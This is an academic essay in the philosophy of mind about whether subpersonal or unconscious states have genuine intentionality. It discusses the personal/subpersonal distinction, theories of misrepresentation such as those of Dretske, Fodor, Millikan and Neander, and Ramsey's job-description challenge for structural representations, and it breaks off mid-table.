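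## Whether subpersonal means unconscious

The state that guides D.F.'s hand belongs to a part of her visual system, and philosophers often call such states subpersonal. They have used the word in at least three ways, none of which is equivalent to "unconscious", although many philosophers use it as if it meant that. If it did, someone who thinks that all intentionality comes from consciousness could conclude that no subpersonal state is about anything.

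### Dennett's two kinds of explanation

Daniel Dennett introduced the term "subpersonal" in his 1969 book *Content and Consciousness*, with pain as his example. Suppose someone touches a hot pan and pulls her hand away. In a passage that Hornsby (2000) quotes in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, Dennett says we can explain this by saying that she is in pain, that she knows where it hurts and that this made her react. According to him, nothing more can be said in terms of people and their sensations, so any further explanation must be at "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". An account of the nerve signals behind a pain is therefore subpersonal, even though the pain is conscious.

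Drayson (2012) contrasts personal and subpersonal explanations in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*. A personal explanation usually cites earlier mental events that led someone to act, as we might explain a broken window by citing the stone that hit it. A subpersonal explanation accounts for an ability by describing how a person's parts work together, as we might explain how glass shatters by describing its molecular structure.

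The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Baddeley and Hitch's 1974 model of working memory. According to the model, people can do sums in their heads because one component stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a third coordinates the other two. Some of this activity may well be conscious, since people often notice themselves silently repeating a number they want to remember.

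Drayson and Dänzer disagree about what Dennett originally meant to defend. Drayson says Dennett was defending psychologists who ascribed mental states to parts of people. Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, replies that Dennett still rejected this practice in 1969. Dennett then allowed only that states of the nervous system could have content. He had changed his mind by 1978.

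### Reasons and causes

John McDowell, Jennifer Hornsby and others connected Dennett's distinction with Wilfrid Sellars's older distinction between the "space of reasons" and the "space of causes". On this version, a personal explanation gives reasons. It shows that what someone did made sense given what they thought and wanted, for example that a person got on a bus because they thought it went to Westminster. A subpersonal explanation gives causes, and shows only how one event led to another.

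Hornsby argues that the difference between the personal and subpersonal levels is more than the difference between a whole and its parts. A gas is a whole made of molecules, and physicists can explain its pressure by the motion of the molecules, but both descriptions are impersonal. She thinks nothing comparable is possible for people, because facts about someone's brain could not show why it made sense for them to get on the bus.

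In *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson says this is no longer Dennett's distinction. Dennett was contrasting people with their parts, and he included pains at the personal level as well as beliefs and desires. Drayson also thinks Dennett regarded both kinds of explanation as psychological, whereas McDowell and Hornsby apply mental terms only to persons. The point about pain is weaker against Hornsby, who says a person may understandably move her hand because it hurts.

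Defining "subpersonal" so that subpersonal explanations can never mention mental states would imply that no subpersonal state is about anything in the way a thought is. But the definition would depend on a controversial theory of the mind, which, as Drayson says, needs its own argument.

### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, drew a different distinction. Subdoxastic states are psychological states that help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of Stich's examples comes from Bela Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with random black and white dots and showed one copy to each eye. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, people saw that section in front of or behind the rest. Their visual systems must have registered the difference between the two images, but people were aware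 only of the apparent depth.

Stich thinks that such states differ from beliefs in two ways. The first is that people have no conscious access to them. If you believe that Paris is in France and someone asks you whether it is, you will normally say yes, and even if you keep quiet you will be aware of thinking it. Stich allows that something like repression can block this. But no amount of attention seems to make people aware of the grammatical rules their brains use.

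The second difference is that subdoxastic states are inferentially isolated, meaning they can combine with few of a person's beliefs to produce new ones. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, then Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If the linguist also believes that English has the rule, they will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is merely stored in the part of their brain that processes language, they won't draw that conclusion. The stored rule leads only to a narrow range of beliefs, such as beliefs about what someone has just said.

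A state can be isolated without being completely inaccessible. E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, with her pupils enlarged in one. They found her more attractive in that photograph but could not say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. But until they noticed, they could not combine the information with what they knew about her other features. Stich thinks asking about the pupils would have caused the men to form a new belief, unlike asking for their mother's maiden name, which would have brought an existing belief to mind.

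On Stich's account, a state represents something to the extent that it resembles the belief with that content, in its causes, its effects or the inferences it enters into. There is no minimum degree of resemblance, and how much is needed depends on the purposes of the research. This suits the separation view, because a state could represent in this sense without having every feature of a belief. But it does not follow from a state's being subdoxastic that it lacks phenomenal consciousness. Access in Stich's sense depends on what people can report and become aware of, and inflationists think that some states have a felt character that people never notice.

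Many philosophers now say "subpersonal" when they mean "subdoxastic". Drayson objects that Stich counted beliefs, too, as states of a subsystem, so a theory that divides a person into subsystems can include them. Jerry Fodor's theory does this by treating belief as a certain computational relation to an internal representation. If he is right, the same state can appear in an everyday explanation of what someone did and in a subpersonal explanation of how their mind works.

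Drayson gives an argument of José Bermúdez's as an example of the confusion this causes:

1. Fodor's theory is about subpersonal states.
2. Subpersonal states are cut off from conscious evaluation and self-criticism.
3. So Fodor's theory cannot explain how people evaluate their own thoughts.

The first premise is true if "subpersonal" covers all the states of a person's subsystems, including beliefs. The second is true only if the term covers subdoxastic states alone, so the conclusion does not follow.

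Drayson finds a similar problem in Kriegel's account of the two visual streams, in which dorsal representations are subpersonal and ventral ones potentially personal. The two-streams theory is subpersonal throughout, because it explains what people can do by what parts of their brains do. If the state that guides D.F.'s grip differs from ventral states, it is because nothing in her conscious experience corresponds to it.

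### Descriptions, and whether there are levels at all

Dänzer thinks that Drayson was wrong to tie the distinction to two patterns of explanation. For example, Paul can recognise flying mammals because he knows that bats are the only ones and knows what they look like. This explanation is clearly about a person, but it does not seem to cite any earlier event. Conversely, some theories of communication describe a sequence of events that all take place in subsystems of the hearer's mind.

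He therefore applies the distinction first to descriptions, and classes an explanation as personal or subpersonal by the descriptions it contains. A description is personal if it is transparently about someone's mental events or intentional actions. It is subpersonal if it is transparently about a person's parts or internal organisation. "Transparently" means that the subject matter is obvious to anyone who fully understands the description. Some functionalists think "Paul believes that snow is white" is about Paul's internal organisation. Even if they are right, this is not obvious, so the sentence still counts as personal.

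On this proposal, a single state could have both a personal and a subpersonal description. Dänzer also accepts that "Paul has a tear in his right calf muscle" is subpersonal, so the label implies little about whether something is a representation. He deliberately keeps the distinction neutral so that philosophers with different theories can use it to ask how everyday explanations relate to scientific ones. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026) still describes that question as unresolved.

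Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, would rather abandon the distinction between personal and subpersonal levels. He lists twelve features that philosophers have associated with the personal level, such as being conscious, belonging to the whole organism and making actions rational. But a list of differences does not establish that there are two levels. Statues and train cars also differ in many ways, and nobody infers that reality has a statue level and a train-car level. Rupert argues that cognitive scientists build models to account for data, such as reaction times, that these models can include beliefs and conscious states alongside unconscious processes, and that assigning these to levels does not improve the models.

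Rupert mainly objects to philosophers who dismiss scientific evidence as merely subpersonal. An example would be ignoring what D.F.'s dorsal stream does on the grounds that intentionality is a personal matter. Rupert is right that the label is not a good enough reason to dismiss the evidence. But his argument does not undermine the difference between conscious and unconscious states, since he expects that the best models may well include conscious ones. The separation view could therefore survive without a personal level.

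### Sorting the cases

In the table below, a personal state belongs to the whole person, and "conscious" means phenomenally conscious.

| | Conscious | Unconscious |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | pains; passing thoughts | standing beliefs; implicit attitudes (disputed); the visual states behind blindsight guesses (disputed) |
| Subpersonal | disputed whether there are any | early vision; syntactic parsing |

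The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses standing beliefs to question whether personal states have to be conscious. A person may never have thought about whether oranges are green, but will leave them out when asked to pick out the green fruit. Westfall's *Constructing Persons* makes the same point about character traits, and suggests that personal states are just the kinds that people recognise in everyday psychology. Few philosophers deny that standing beliefs belong to the person, but they disagree about the nature of these beliefs, and Galen Strawson denies that they are even mental.

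**Implicit attitudes.** Some people sincerely defend anti-racist views but sort items in a psychological test in line with racial stereotypes. This bias counts as a personal state if such states only have to guide behaviour, but not if people must be able to introspect and endorse them. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, suggests that both personal and subpersonal descriptions could be correct. A person might have beliefs that guide them only in some situations, and separate stores of information in their brain might explain why.

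A person with blindsight makes guesses consciously, so the dispute is about the visual state behind the guess. If Phillips is right, this state is personal and conscious. Burge would call it personal but unconscious. It could also belong only to a subsystem, in which case it is subpersonal.

A bump lit from above can produce the same retinal image as a hollow lit from below. Early vision resolves the ambiguity by treating the light as coming from above, and it can do this even when the person believes otherwise. That is a good reason to ascribe the assumption to the visual system. But Drayson notes that one could still say the person believes the light comes from above for the purpose of seeing and believes the opposite for other purposes.

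English speakers say "cute old purple house" and not "purple old cute house", although many are unaware that they follow an order. The ability seems to belong to the speaker, while the steps by which the brain parses a sentence seem to belong to a subsystem. Rupert points out that the grammar of a description will not settle whether something belongs to the person or to a subsystem, because we can always make the person the subject of the sentence, as in "John is such that his cognitive system applies a certain rule".

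Inflationists would reclassify some or all of the unconscious states as conscious. This could fill the fourth cell, for conscious subpersonal states, but Elton (2000) claims in *Consciousness* that consciousness is found only at the personal level of explanation. Drayson, by contrast, says that subpersonal explanations can mention conscious states.

It is fairly easy to give subpersonal descriptions of conscious states. For instance, Peter Carruthers proposes that conscious states are those available to many of the mind's subsystems. If he is right, this account of a person's internal organisation describes conscious states. It is harder to find a conscious state that belongs to a part of a person and not to the person. An experience of width in D.F.'s dorsal stream that she did not share would be an example, but there is no good evidence for one.

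The separation view assigns intentionality according to whether a state is conscious, not whether it is personal. On Mendelovici's version, standing beliefs lack intentionality although they are personal, and an experience confined to the dorsal stream would have intentionality although it was subpersonal. So calling the state that guides D.F.'s hand subpersonal does not show that it isn't about anything. To show that, a defender of the view has to argue that the state is unconscious and that unconscious states have no intentionality. D.F.'s inability to report the width is some evidence that the state is unconscious, but it is not evidence that unconscious states lack intentionality.

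### Can only a whole person represent something?

One argument concludes that subpersonal states are not about anything because they are subpersonal. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles one, that it sees, is blind or is conscious. Bennett and Hacker, whom Drayson quotes, conclude that it makes no sense to apply psychological words to the brain. They call doing so the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. If "represents" is like "wet", which applies to water but not to its hydrogen and oxygen atoms, then D.F. can represent the width of a block but no part of her brain can.

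The same description can sometimes apply to both a part and the whole, as when a wall and its bricks are both red. Dennett replies to Bennett and Hacker that parts of the brain do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing", and that the likeness justifies extending those words to them. Wittgenstein's own remark allows this, because it includes whatever resembles a human being.

A related worry is that psychologists cannot explain a person's intelligence by positing intelligent parts, because they would then have to explain the intelligence of the parts. They can avoid this regress if each part does something simpler than the whole, and its own parts do something simpler still, until the remaining tasks are plainly mechanical.

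Dennett's comparison is a good defence of what psychologists do, but it does not show that the state in D.F.'s dorsal stream has the intentionality of a conscious thought. The comparison is about what parts of the brain do, and the separation view already allows that those parts represent things in a functional sense.

The mereological objection also gives the separation view little support. It limits what we can ascribe psychological states to, but does not require those states to be conscious. Someone who accepted it could say that D.F. herself unconsciously represents the width of the block, and that a state in her dorsal stream enables this. This claim ascribes nothing psychological to a part of her brain, but the separation view has to reject it if "represents" means real aboutness.

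## Misrepresentation, and whether the capacity for error is enough for content

If D.F. reached for a narrow block and opened her fingers too wide, a psychologist might say that her dorsal stream had misrepresented the width. When a tree adds no ring in a year of terrible weather, its rings no longer match its age, but nobody would say that they misrepresent it. Many philosophers think that this capacity for error separates having content from merely carrying information. If they are right, and the state in D.F.'s dorsal stream can be wrong about a width, then that state has content whether or not it is conscious. Someone who holds the separation view must then explain why having this content is not the same as being about the width.

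The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses measles to illustrate the difference. Unless Colleen has measles, her spots don't mean that she has it. The sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether she has it or not, so it can be false. Beliefs can be false in the same way. According to the encyclopedia's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state can be a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others. Philosophers since Paul Grice have often treated a capacity for error as essential to representation in general.

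### A detector that is usually wrong

Imagine a small animal with a brain cell that makes it run for cover. Predators are nearby 10% of the time. The cell fires in 95% of those cases and in 20% of the others, so

$$P(\text{fires}) = 0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.275,$$

$$P(\text{predator} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{0.095}{0.275} \approx 0.35.$$

About two thirds of the firings are false alarms. The cell still carries information about predators. Writing $H(p)$ for the entropy of an event with probability $p$, the mutual information is

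$$H(0.275) - \big[0.1\,H(0.95) + 0.9\,H(0.2)\big] \approx 0.849 - 0.678 \approx 0.17 \text{ bits}.$$

Without the cell, the uncertainty about whether a predator is nearby is 0.47 bits, so the cell removes about 36% of it.

This calculation involves no notion of a mistake. A cell that fired exactly when this one was silent would carry the same 0.17 bits, although an animal that ran whenever that cell fired would soon die.

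If we try to get from information to content by saying that the cell represents whatever makes it fire, the cell can never be wrong. It fires on 275 of 1,000 occasions. Suppose that predators cause 95 of these firings, falling branches and other looming dark shapes cause 150, and random nerve activity causes 30. The cell would then represent "predator, or other looming dark shape, or random nerve activity", and all 275 firings would be correct, because each apparent mistake would add its cause to the list of things the cell represents. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a list joined by "or" is a disjunction.

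Mendelovici and Bourget point out that disjunctive contents are not a problem in themselves, since someone could have a concept that means "mouse or rat". They are a problem when a cow on a dark night makes a person think of a horse, because we already know that our concept of a horse does not mean "horse or cow on a dark night". We don't already know what the animal's cell represents.

### Four attempts to make room for error

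In 1981, Fred Dretske proposed that what causes a state during a learning period fixes its content, so the state can be wrong afterwards. Fodor replied that a branch would also have set off the cell during the learning period if one had fallen then. So the animal could equally well have learned to detect anything that is either a predator or a branch. Appealing to a teacher's intention that it learn only about predators would explain one mind's content by another's.

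Dretske later suggested that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In this sense, a state indicates something only if, given suitable background conditions, that thing is certain to be there. The cell therefore indicates predators only in conditions that exclude branches. But things often fail to perform their functions, so a state can represent something that isn't there.

Dretske noticed a difficulty with this. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down into mud with little oxygen, where they can survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The same difficulty arises for the animal's cell. If its function is to indicate predators, 180 of the 275 firings are errors, but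 if it is to indicate looming shapes, only the 30 random firings are.

Dretske answered that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new signs of it, because then there is no fixed list of signs for the state to represent instead. This would deny determinate content to an innate detector that cannot learn, and Dretske seems to have dropped the general requirement two years later.

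Fodor's own solution is to compare the causal links. Branches set off the cell only because predators do. If predators stopped setting it off, branches would stop too, but predators might still set it off even if branches didn't. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence, and holds that the state represents the cause on which the others depend.

This proposal has a problem when the cell detects predators by how they look. If predators became pale and no longer loomed up as dark shapes, they would stop setting off the cell, but dark looming shapes would still set it off. If dark looming shapes stopped setting it off, predators that it detects by their shape would stop too. The link to predators therefore depends on the link to shapes, so the proposal implies that the cell represents shapes rather than predators. If the cell also responds to smells and sounds, there may be no single link on which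 all the others depend, in which case the theory gives it no content.

Random activity is a further problem, because it would set off the cell even if predators didn't. Adams and Aizawa make this objection with the examples of drugs and electrodes. It is also unclear why the link between branches and the cell should depend on the link between predators and the cell, as Fodor requires. A theory of content can't use the obvious explanation, that the animal mistakes branches for predators, because it assumes the content that the theory is meant to explain.

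Ruth Millikan's theory does not require the cell to be reliable. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The splash represents danger at that place and time, because the presence of danger explains how diving helped beavers in the past. Likewise, the cell represents a predator because running for cover helped the animal's ancestors when a predator was present, so all 180 false alarms are errors.

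But running for cover presumably helped only if the predator was hungry and wasn't standing between the animal and its burrow. Karen Neander objected that Millikan would have to include every such condition in the content. Millikan replied that a visual system can have the function of matching a condition only if it can pick up information about that condition. The restriction is sensible, but it seems to make content depend partly on what the detector responds to, which is where Neander's own theory starts.

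On Neander's theory, a sensory state represents what natural selection favoured the system for responding to. The animal's visual system responds to things because they are dark and looming, and whether they are predators affects it only through how they look. So the cell represents a dark looming shape. It does not represent the pattern of light on the retina, because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the shape. This fits the usual assumption in vision science that the visual system represents the surface features of things before it represents properties such as being dangerous.

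The drawback is that running from a branch involves no perceptual error. Ganson also objects that some visual cues correlate with distance without being caused by it, so Neander can't count states based on them as representing distance. If so, D.F.'s grip could also be a problem for Neander, since it depends on cues to distance.

| Account | What a firing represents | Errors among 275 firings |
|---|---|---|
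| Whatever makes the cell fire | a predator, a looming branch or random activity | 0 |
| Dretske's later theory | a predator or a looming shape, depending on the function | 180 or 30 |
| Fodor | a looming shape at best | 30 at most |
| Millikan | a predator | 180 |
| Neander | a looming shape | 30 |

Millikan and Neander agree that the 30 random firings are errors and disagree only about the 150 caused by looming shapes. Daniel Dennett thinks this sort of indeterminacy is harmless, and he may be right when the aim is to explain what the animal does. A biologist can say that the cell responds to looming shapes and that this helps the animal escape predators, without deciding whether the cell represents the shapes or the predators. Such indeterminacy is harder to accept in a person's thought of a horse, since people can usually tell whether they are thinking of a horse or of a shape.

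### Three levels of representation

Many scientists avoid choosing among these theories by using "representation" in different ways for different purposes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the main uses in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels.

At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about. A person's heart rate, for example, represents how excited they are. At Level 2, the information must be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. The retina carries information about which objects a person is looking at, but a simple decoder could read this information only after much more processing. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state, which is close to what Pohl and colleagues call functionality.

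Misrepresentation is impossible at Level 1. Suppose someone puts on prism glasses that flip their view left to right. At first they reach left for things on their right, but their visual system carries as much information about where things are as it did before.

Level 2 allows for error because it brings in a task. The fusiform face area is a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Baker and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that it responds to an electrical socket that looks like a face exactly as it does to a face, though the study they refer to did find differences. At Level 1, the area represents "face or face-like object". If its task is to detect other people, its response to the socket is a misrepresentation. Format can also cause error. The responses to faces and sockets might differ in a way that the decoder is too simple to use, so it confuses the two.

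At Level 3, researchers start with a particular failure and look for the state that caused it. If a hand closes on empty air, some state probably had the effects it would normally have if an object were there. Baker and colleagues also describe a kind of error they call misuse, as when the brain of the person wearing prisms has usable information about where the object is, but that information guides the hand to the wrong place.

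Errors at Level 2 depend on how a researcher describes the task. The animal's cell makes 180 errors if the task is to avoid predators, but 30 if the task is to run from looming shapes. Baker and colleagues accept this and say that different descriptions of a task need not conflict. Level 3 is more objective in one way, because whether a state caused an animal to run does not depend on anyone's description. But whether running was a failure still depends on the animal's goals.

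This makes the framework useful to scientists but limits what it can show about intentionality. A person who believes that a bus is coming is wrong if no bus is coming, however anyone describes their task. Baker and colleagues add that a system could plausibly have representations at all three levels without having a mind or understanding anything. If so, the capacity for error at Level 2 or 3 is not enough for the kind of aboutness that distinguishes minds.

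### Learning from mistakes

In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski defend the stronger claim that misrepresentation really occurs in unconscious parts of the mind. They argue that without it we could not explain how people learn from some of their mistakes.

They begin with a conscious case. Alice wants to get to her university and waits for a bus that usually comes at 9:05. She doesn't know that the company cancelled the service the day before. Waiting will not get her there, but it is rational given her false belief that the bus will come. A dog that digs for a bone its owner has already taken away is in a similar position.

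Their second example is Bob, who takes part in an experiment with masked signals. He learns to hold back certain movements in response to signals that he does not consciously see. Since he is unaware of the signals, Bielecka and Miłkowski attribute his successes and failures to subpersonal mechanisms. In outline, they argue:

1. Bob's subpersonal mechanisms are working properly.
2. If they work properly and represent his situation well enough, they select means that are likely to achieve his goals.
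3. Sometimes they select means that are not likely to do so.
4. So on those occasions they do not represent his situation well enough.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than it looks. A mechanism that represents nothing also fails to represent Bob's situation well enough. To conclude that Bob's mechanisms misrepresent, we have to assume that they represent something. This is easy to grant for Alice, because she can say she was expecting a bus, but Bob can't say anything comparable about the signals.

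Bielecka and Miłkowski rely on learning to fill this gap. Bob's mechanisms become more successful over time, and they think the best explanation is that the mechanisms' representations become more accurate. They admit that adjusting to a discrepancy is not sufficient for representation. The Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, adjusts to discrepancies but cannot check whether its own response to the speed is accurate. A more advanced controller could compare two independent speed gauges and make a correction if they disagreed. Fodor drew a similar contrast between a frog, which can't tell flies from the small pellets it also snaps at, and Macbeth, who may be startled by a dagger that isn't there but can find out that it isn't.

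By this standard, the small animal's cell does not misrepresent anything if the animal runs whenever the cell fires. It might misrepresent if the animal also had a sense of smell that could cancel the alarm and make the cell less sensitive to branches. This improves on Level 2 because the error makes a difference to the animal itself and not just to a researcher. But the animal detects only a disagreement between two of its own states, and it would detect nothing if both were wrong in the same way. Someone who holds the separation view can describe the whole process in terms of what these states track and how they affect each other, without saying that either is about a predator in the way that Alice's belief is about a bus.

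### Is failing at a function the same as being inaccurate?

The pineal gland's function is to secrete the hormone melatonin. A damaged gland may fail to do this, but it is not inaccurate about anything. Someone who holds the separation view could likewise say that the animal's cell fails to perform its function when it fires at a branch, and that "misrepresentation" is just a name for this failure.

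Conscious experiences seem different. In a 1998 argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in detail, Charles Siewert considers an experience in which it looks to you as if there is something X-shaped in a certain place. The way it looks to you is accurate if there is such a thing there and inaccurate if there isn't. Unlike a mark on paper, the experience doesn't have to be interpreted first. Siewert concludes that having the experience is enough to make you assessable for accuracy.

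One might object that an experience gets its accuracy conditions from some interpretation that always accompanies it. Siewert argues that none of the likely sources of interpretation can supply them. Gertler worries instead that having a certain content might produce the felt character, rather than the other way round, which would explain equally well why they occur together. Siewert has replied to this, but even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that some intentionality is phenomenal. It leaves open whether states that aren't conscious can also be accurate or inaccurate.

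The comparison with the pineal gland is also flawed. Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that a system can misrepresent often while working just as it evolved to. Suppose running for cover uses 1 unit of the animal's energy, and staying put when a predator is nearby does harm equivalent to losing 100 units. Compare the animal's cell with a stricter one that fires for 60% of predators and on only 2% of other occasions.

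| | Original cell | Stricter cell |
|---|---|---|
| Firings in 1,000 occasions | 275 | 78 |
| Share of firings with a predator present | 35% | 77% |
| Predators missed | 5 | 40 |
| Total cost | 275 + 500 = 775 | 78 + 4,000 = 4,078 |

When the stricter cell fires, it is right far more often than the original, but the animal is much better off with the original. Natural selection would favour a cell whose alarms are false about two times out of three, so a false alarm is not a malfunction.

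Shea notes that an organism can misrepresent its surroundings and still succeed by luck, so it isn't quite right for someone who holds the separation view to describe an incorrect firing as wasted effort either. Suppose the cell fires and the animal runs, escaping a falling branch that would have crushed it. The effort is not wasted, but the firing is still incorrect if the cell represents predators, as Millikan's theory implies. Conversely, the cell can fire correctly in response to a predator and the animal can trip on the way to its burrow. The difference between correct and incorrect firings is therefore not the same as the difference between working and malfunctioning, or between success and failure, which makes it a good deal like the difference between true and false.

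Defenders of the separation view should therefore concede that unconscious states can be inaccurate in some sense. They still have two reasons to say that an experience is inaccurate in a different sense. The first is that Siewert's experience is accurate or inaccurate in itself, whereas on Millikan's theory the cell's accuracy depends on its history, so the same cell in the swamp duplicate of the animal would never be inaccurate. But this may be a difference in where the two states get their accuracy conditions, rather than in what it is to have them.

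The second reason is that an experience could be wrong every time anyone has it. Mendelovici argues that experiences of colour are like this because they represent properties that no surface has. She also imagines someone who represents objects as intrinsically heavy, meaning heavy wherever they are. Nothing has this property, but the person might wrongly infer that an object that is hard to lift on Earth would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. On Millikan's and Neander's theories, by contrast, a simple detector like the animal's cell must have been right at least some of the time, or natural selection would not have favoured it. If Mendelovici is right about her examples, conscious states can be wrong in a way that these theories do not allow, though Marc Artiga has defended such theories against her examples.

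This second reason does not apply to width. If D.F. opens her fingers as if for a block 8 centimetres wide, and someone else consciously sees the same block as 8 centimetres wide, the same fact would make both states correct. If the block is 5 centimetres wide, both are wrong. The functional theories can explain this without mentioning consciousness, which is a substantial achievement. But Shea, whose theory covers only subpersonal states, allows that other kinds of mental representation may have content of an importantly different kind. So even when two states are correct under the same conditions, it can still be an open question whether both are about the block in the same sense.

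## Detectors, structural representations and the job-description challenge

On the separation view, the state that guides D.F.'s hand represents the width of a block only in that it tracks the width and helps set her grip. But many things respond to one condition and bring about another. If that is all it takes to represent something, a scientist who calls a brain state a representation is saying only that it has certain causes and effects.

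### Ramsey's challenge

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) thinks that cognitive scientists who posit representations in the brain need to explain what these states do that makes them representations and not just causes. He calls this the job-description challenge. Similarly, in his comparison, a biologist who says that an organ contains a pump, and then explains that it works by absorbing a chemical, has described a sponge, because a pump has to move something from one place to another.

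Explaining where a state's content comes from does not meet the challenge. A compass needle can indicate north because its position depends on magnetic north. But it works as a representation because people look at it to find their way, and someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing about this use. Ramsey thinks philosophers such as Fodor and Millikan have mostly worked on content and said too little about what representations do.

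Nobody inside a brain reads its internal states the way a person reads the needle on a gauge, and an inner reader would itself need explaining. So psychologists need to describe what an internal state does in terms of ordinary causes, but in a way that still lets us recognise it as the job of a representation.

Ramsey argues that detectors fail this test. One of his examples is the firing pin of a gun, which strikes the cartridge when someone pulls the trigger. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, explains why the example is a problem for Dretske, who held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The pin's position is good evidence of whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunsmiths include the pin because its position depends on the trigger. The pin therefore seems to have the function of indicating whether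 the trigger has been pulled. Yet we can understand how a gun works without supposing that one part of it represents another.

The same goes for the metal strip in a thermostat and the light-sensitive cell in a smoke detector. Baker and colleagues point out that if merely carrying information were enough to make something a representation, effects would represent their causes and causes would represent their effects, so green leaves would represent past sunlight.

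According to Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* (2018), Ramsey thinks scientists rely on this weak notion when they ascribe representations to edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in frogs and even the traps of Venus flytraps. In a review of Ramsey's book, Sprevak explains that Ramsey would call such states causal relays or dispositions instead and expects research could continue much as before.

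Akagi agrees that firing pins don't represent triggers, but doubts that cognitive scientists have such a simple notion in mind. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, adds that Ramsey's argument shows only that a state is not a representation merely because it indicates something and helps to control behaviour. The state could still be a representation for some further reason. Fruit flies, for example, have nerve cells that respond to temperature and help them avoid extreme heat. These cells may keep the fly cool by informing it where the heat is. This is a fair point, but anyone who thinks the cells are representations must still say what the further reason is.

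### Likeness and the triviality worry

Ramsey thinks that some inner states do meet the challenge, because they work like maps. A map represents a town by having parts whose relations mirror the relations among places in the town. Philosophers call this structural similarity and define it with a mapping. Let $V$ be a set of inner states and $T$ a set of things in the world. The two sets are structurally similar if there is a one-to-one mapping $f$ from $V$ to $T$, and a relation $R$ among the states that corresponds to a relation $R^*$ among the things, such that

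$$R(v_1,v_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R^*\big(f(v_1),f(v_2)\big).$$

On a street map, $f$ takes each dot to a landmark. If $R$ is "is above" and $R^*$ is "is north of", then whenever one dot is above another, the first dot's landmark is north of the second's. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie's version requires this only for some of the states and some of the relations, so a map can leave things out.

Structural similarity is very easy to find. For example, three coins can be paired with three cities of different temperatures in six ways. For each pairing, we can define a relation among the coins that matches "hotter than" by saying that one coin "outranks" another if its city is hotter. The same method works for any two sets of the same size. Even if we allow only natural relations, there will be many accidental likenesses. Morgan remarks that a map of the New York subway might have the same pattern of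 connections as some group of neurons in your brain, though the map surely doesn't represent those neurons.

Structural similarity can't be sufficient for representation, or almost everything would represent almost everything else. The usual answer is that a similarity counts only if the system exploits it, meaning that the similarity helps explain the system's success. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, use James Woodward's theory of causation to make this precise. On Woodward's theory, roughly, one variable causes another if changing the first, without affecting the second in any other way, would change the second in at least some circumstances. So a system exploits a similarity if changing the degree of similarity would change how well the system performs.

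### The rat's map

Their main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing mirrors the distances between places.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine an experimenter distorting this pattern in a rat that has already learned a maze. Suppose the left-hand route to the food is shorter, and the experimenter alters the firing pattern to fit a maze where the right-hand route is shorter. The rat should now choose the wrong route. But if the experimenter also rebuilds the maze to fit the altered pattern, the rat should do as well as before.

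| | Left-hand route is shorter | Right-hand route is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Original firing pattern | rat takes the short route | rat takes the long route |
| Altered firing pattern | rat takes the long route | rat takes the short route |

The firing pattern determines which way the rat turns, but we can predict whether that turn is a good choice only if we know whether the pattern matches the maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski conclude that the likeness between them itself causes the rat to succeed. They don't claim that more likeness is always better, since a map that included every detail would take too long to use.

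The rat's map also seems to work when the rat is somewhere else. While the rat is asleep or planning a route, its place cells can fire in a sequence that corresponds to a path it could take. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski suggest that the rat compares possible routes in this way and picks the shortest. If so, the map guides the rat's choice without responding to anything happening in the maze at the time.

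Facchin takes the strictest account of structural representation from papers that Gładziejewski published in 2015 and 2016. It has four conditions:

- the state is structurally similar to what it represents;
- the system exploits the likeness to guide its actions towards that thing;
- the state can do its work while out of causal contact with that thing;
- the system can detect errors in the state.

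A street map satisfies all four when a person uses it. People can use it to plan a trip to a city they have never visited, and if they keep getting lost, they will conclude that the map is wrong. The rat's map plausibly satisfies them too, provided the rat corrects it after finding a wall where there used to be an opening.

### Detectors as structural representations

Morgan argues that detectors are also structural representations. The strip in a thermostat consists of two metals that expand at different rates, so it curves more as it gets warmer. Suppose its curvature, in arbitrary units, is 1 at 10 degrees, 2 at 20 degrees and 3 at 30 degrees. If we map each curvature to its temperature, a greater curvature always corresponds to a higher temperature. That is a structural similarity, and the thermostat seems to rely on it. Even a detector with only two states has a structure, though a very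 simple one, which matches the presence or absence of something.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the thermostat doesn't exploit this likeness. A strange strip could have the same curvature at 10 degrees but swap the curvatures at the other two temperatures.

| Temperature | Ordinary strip | Altered strip | What the furnace should do |
|---|---|---|---|
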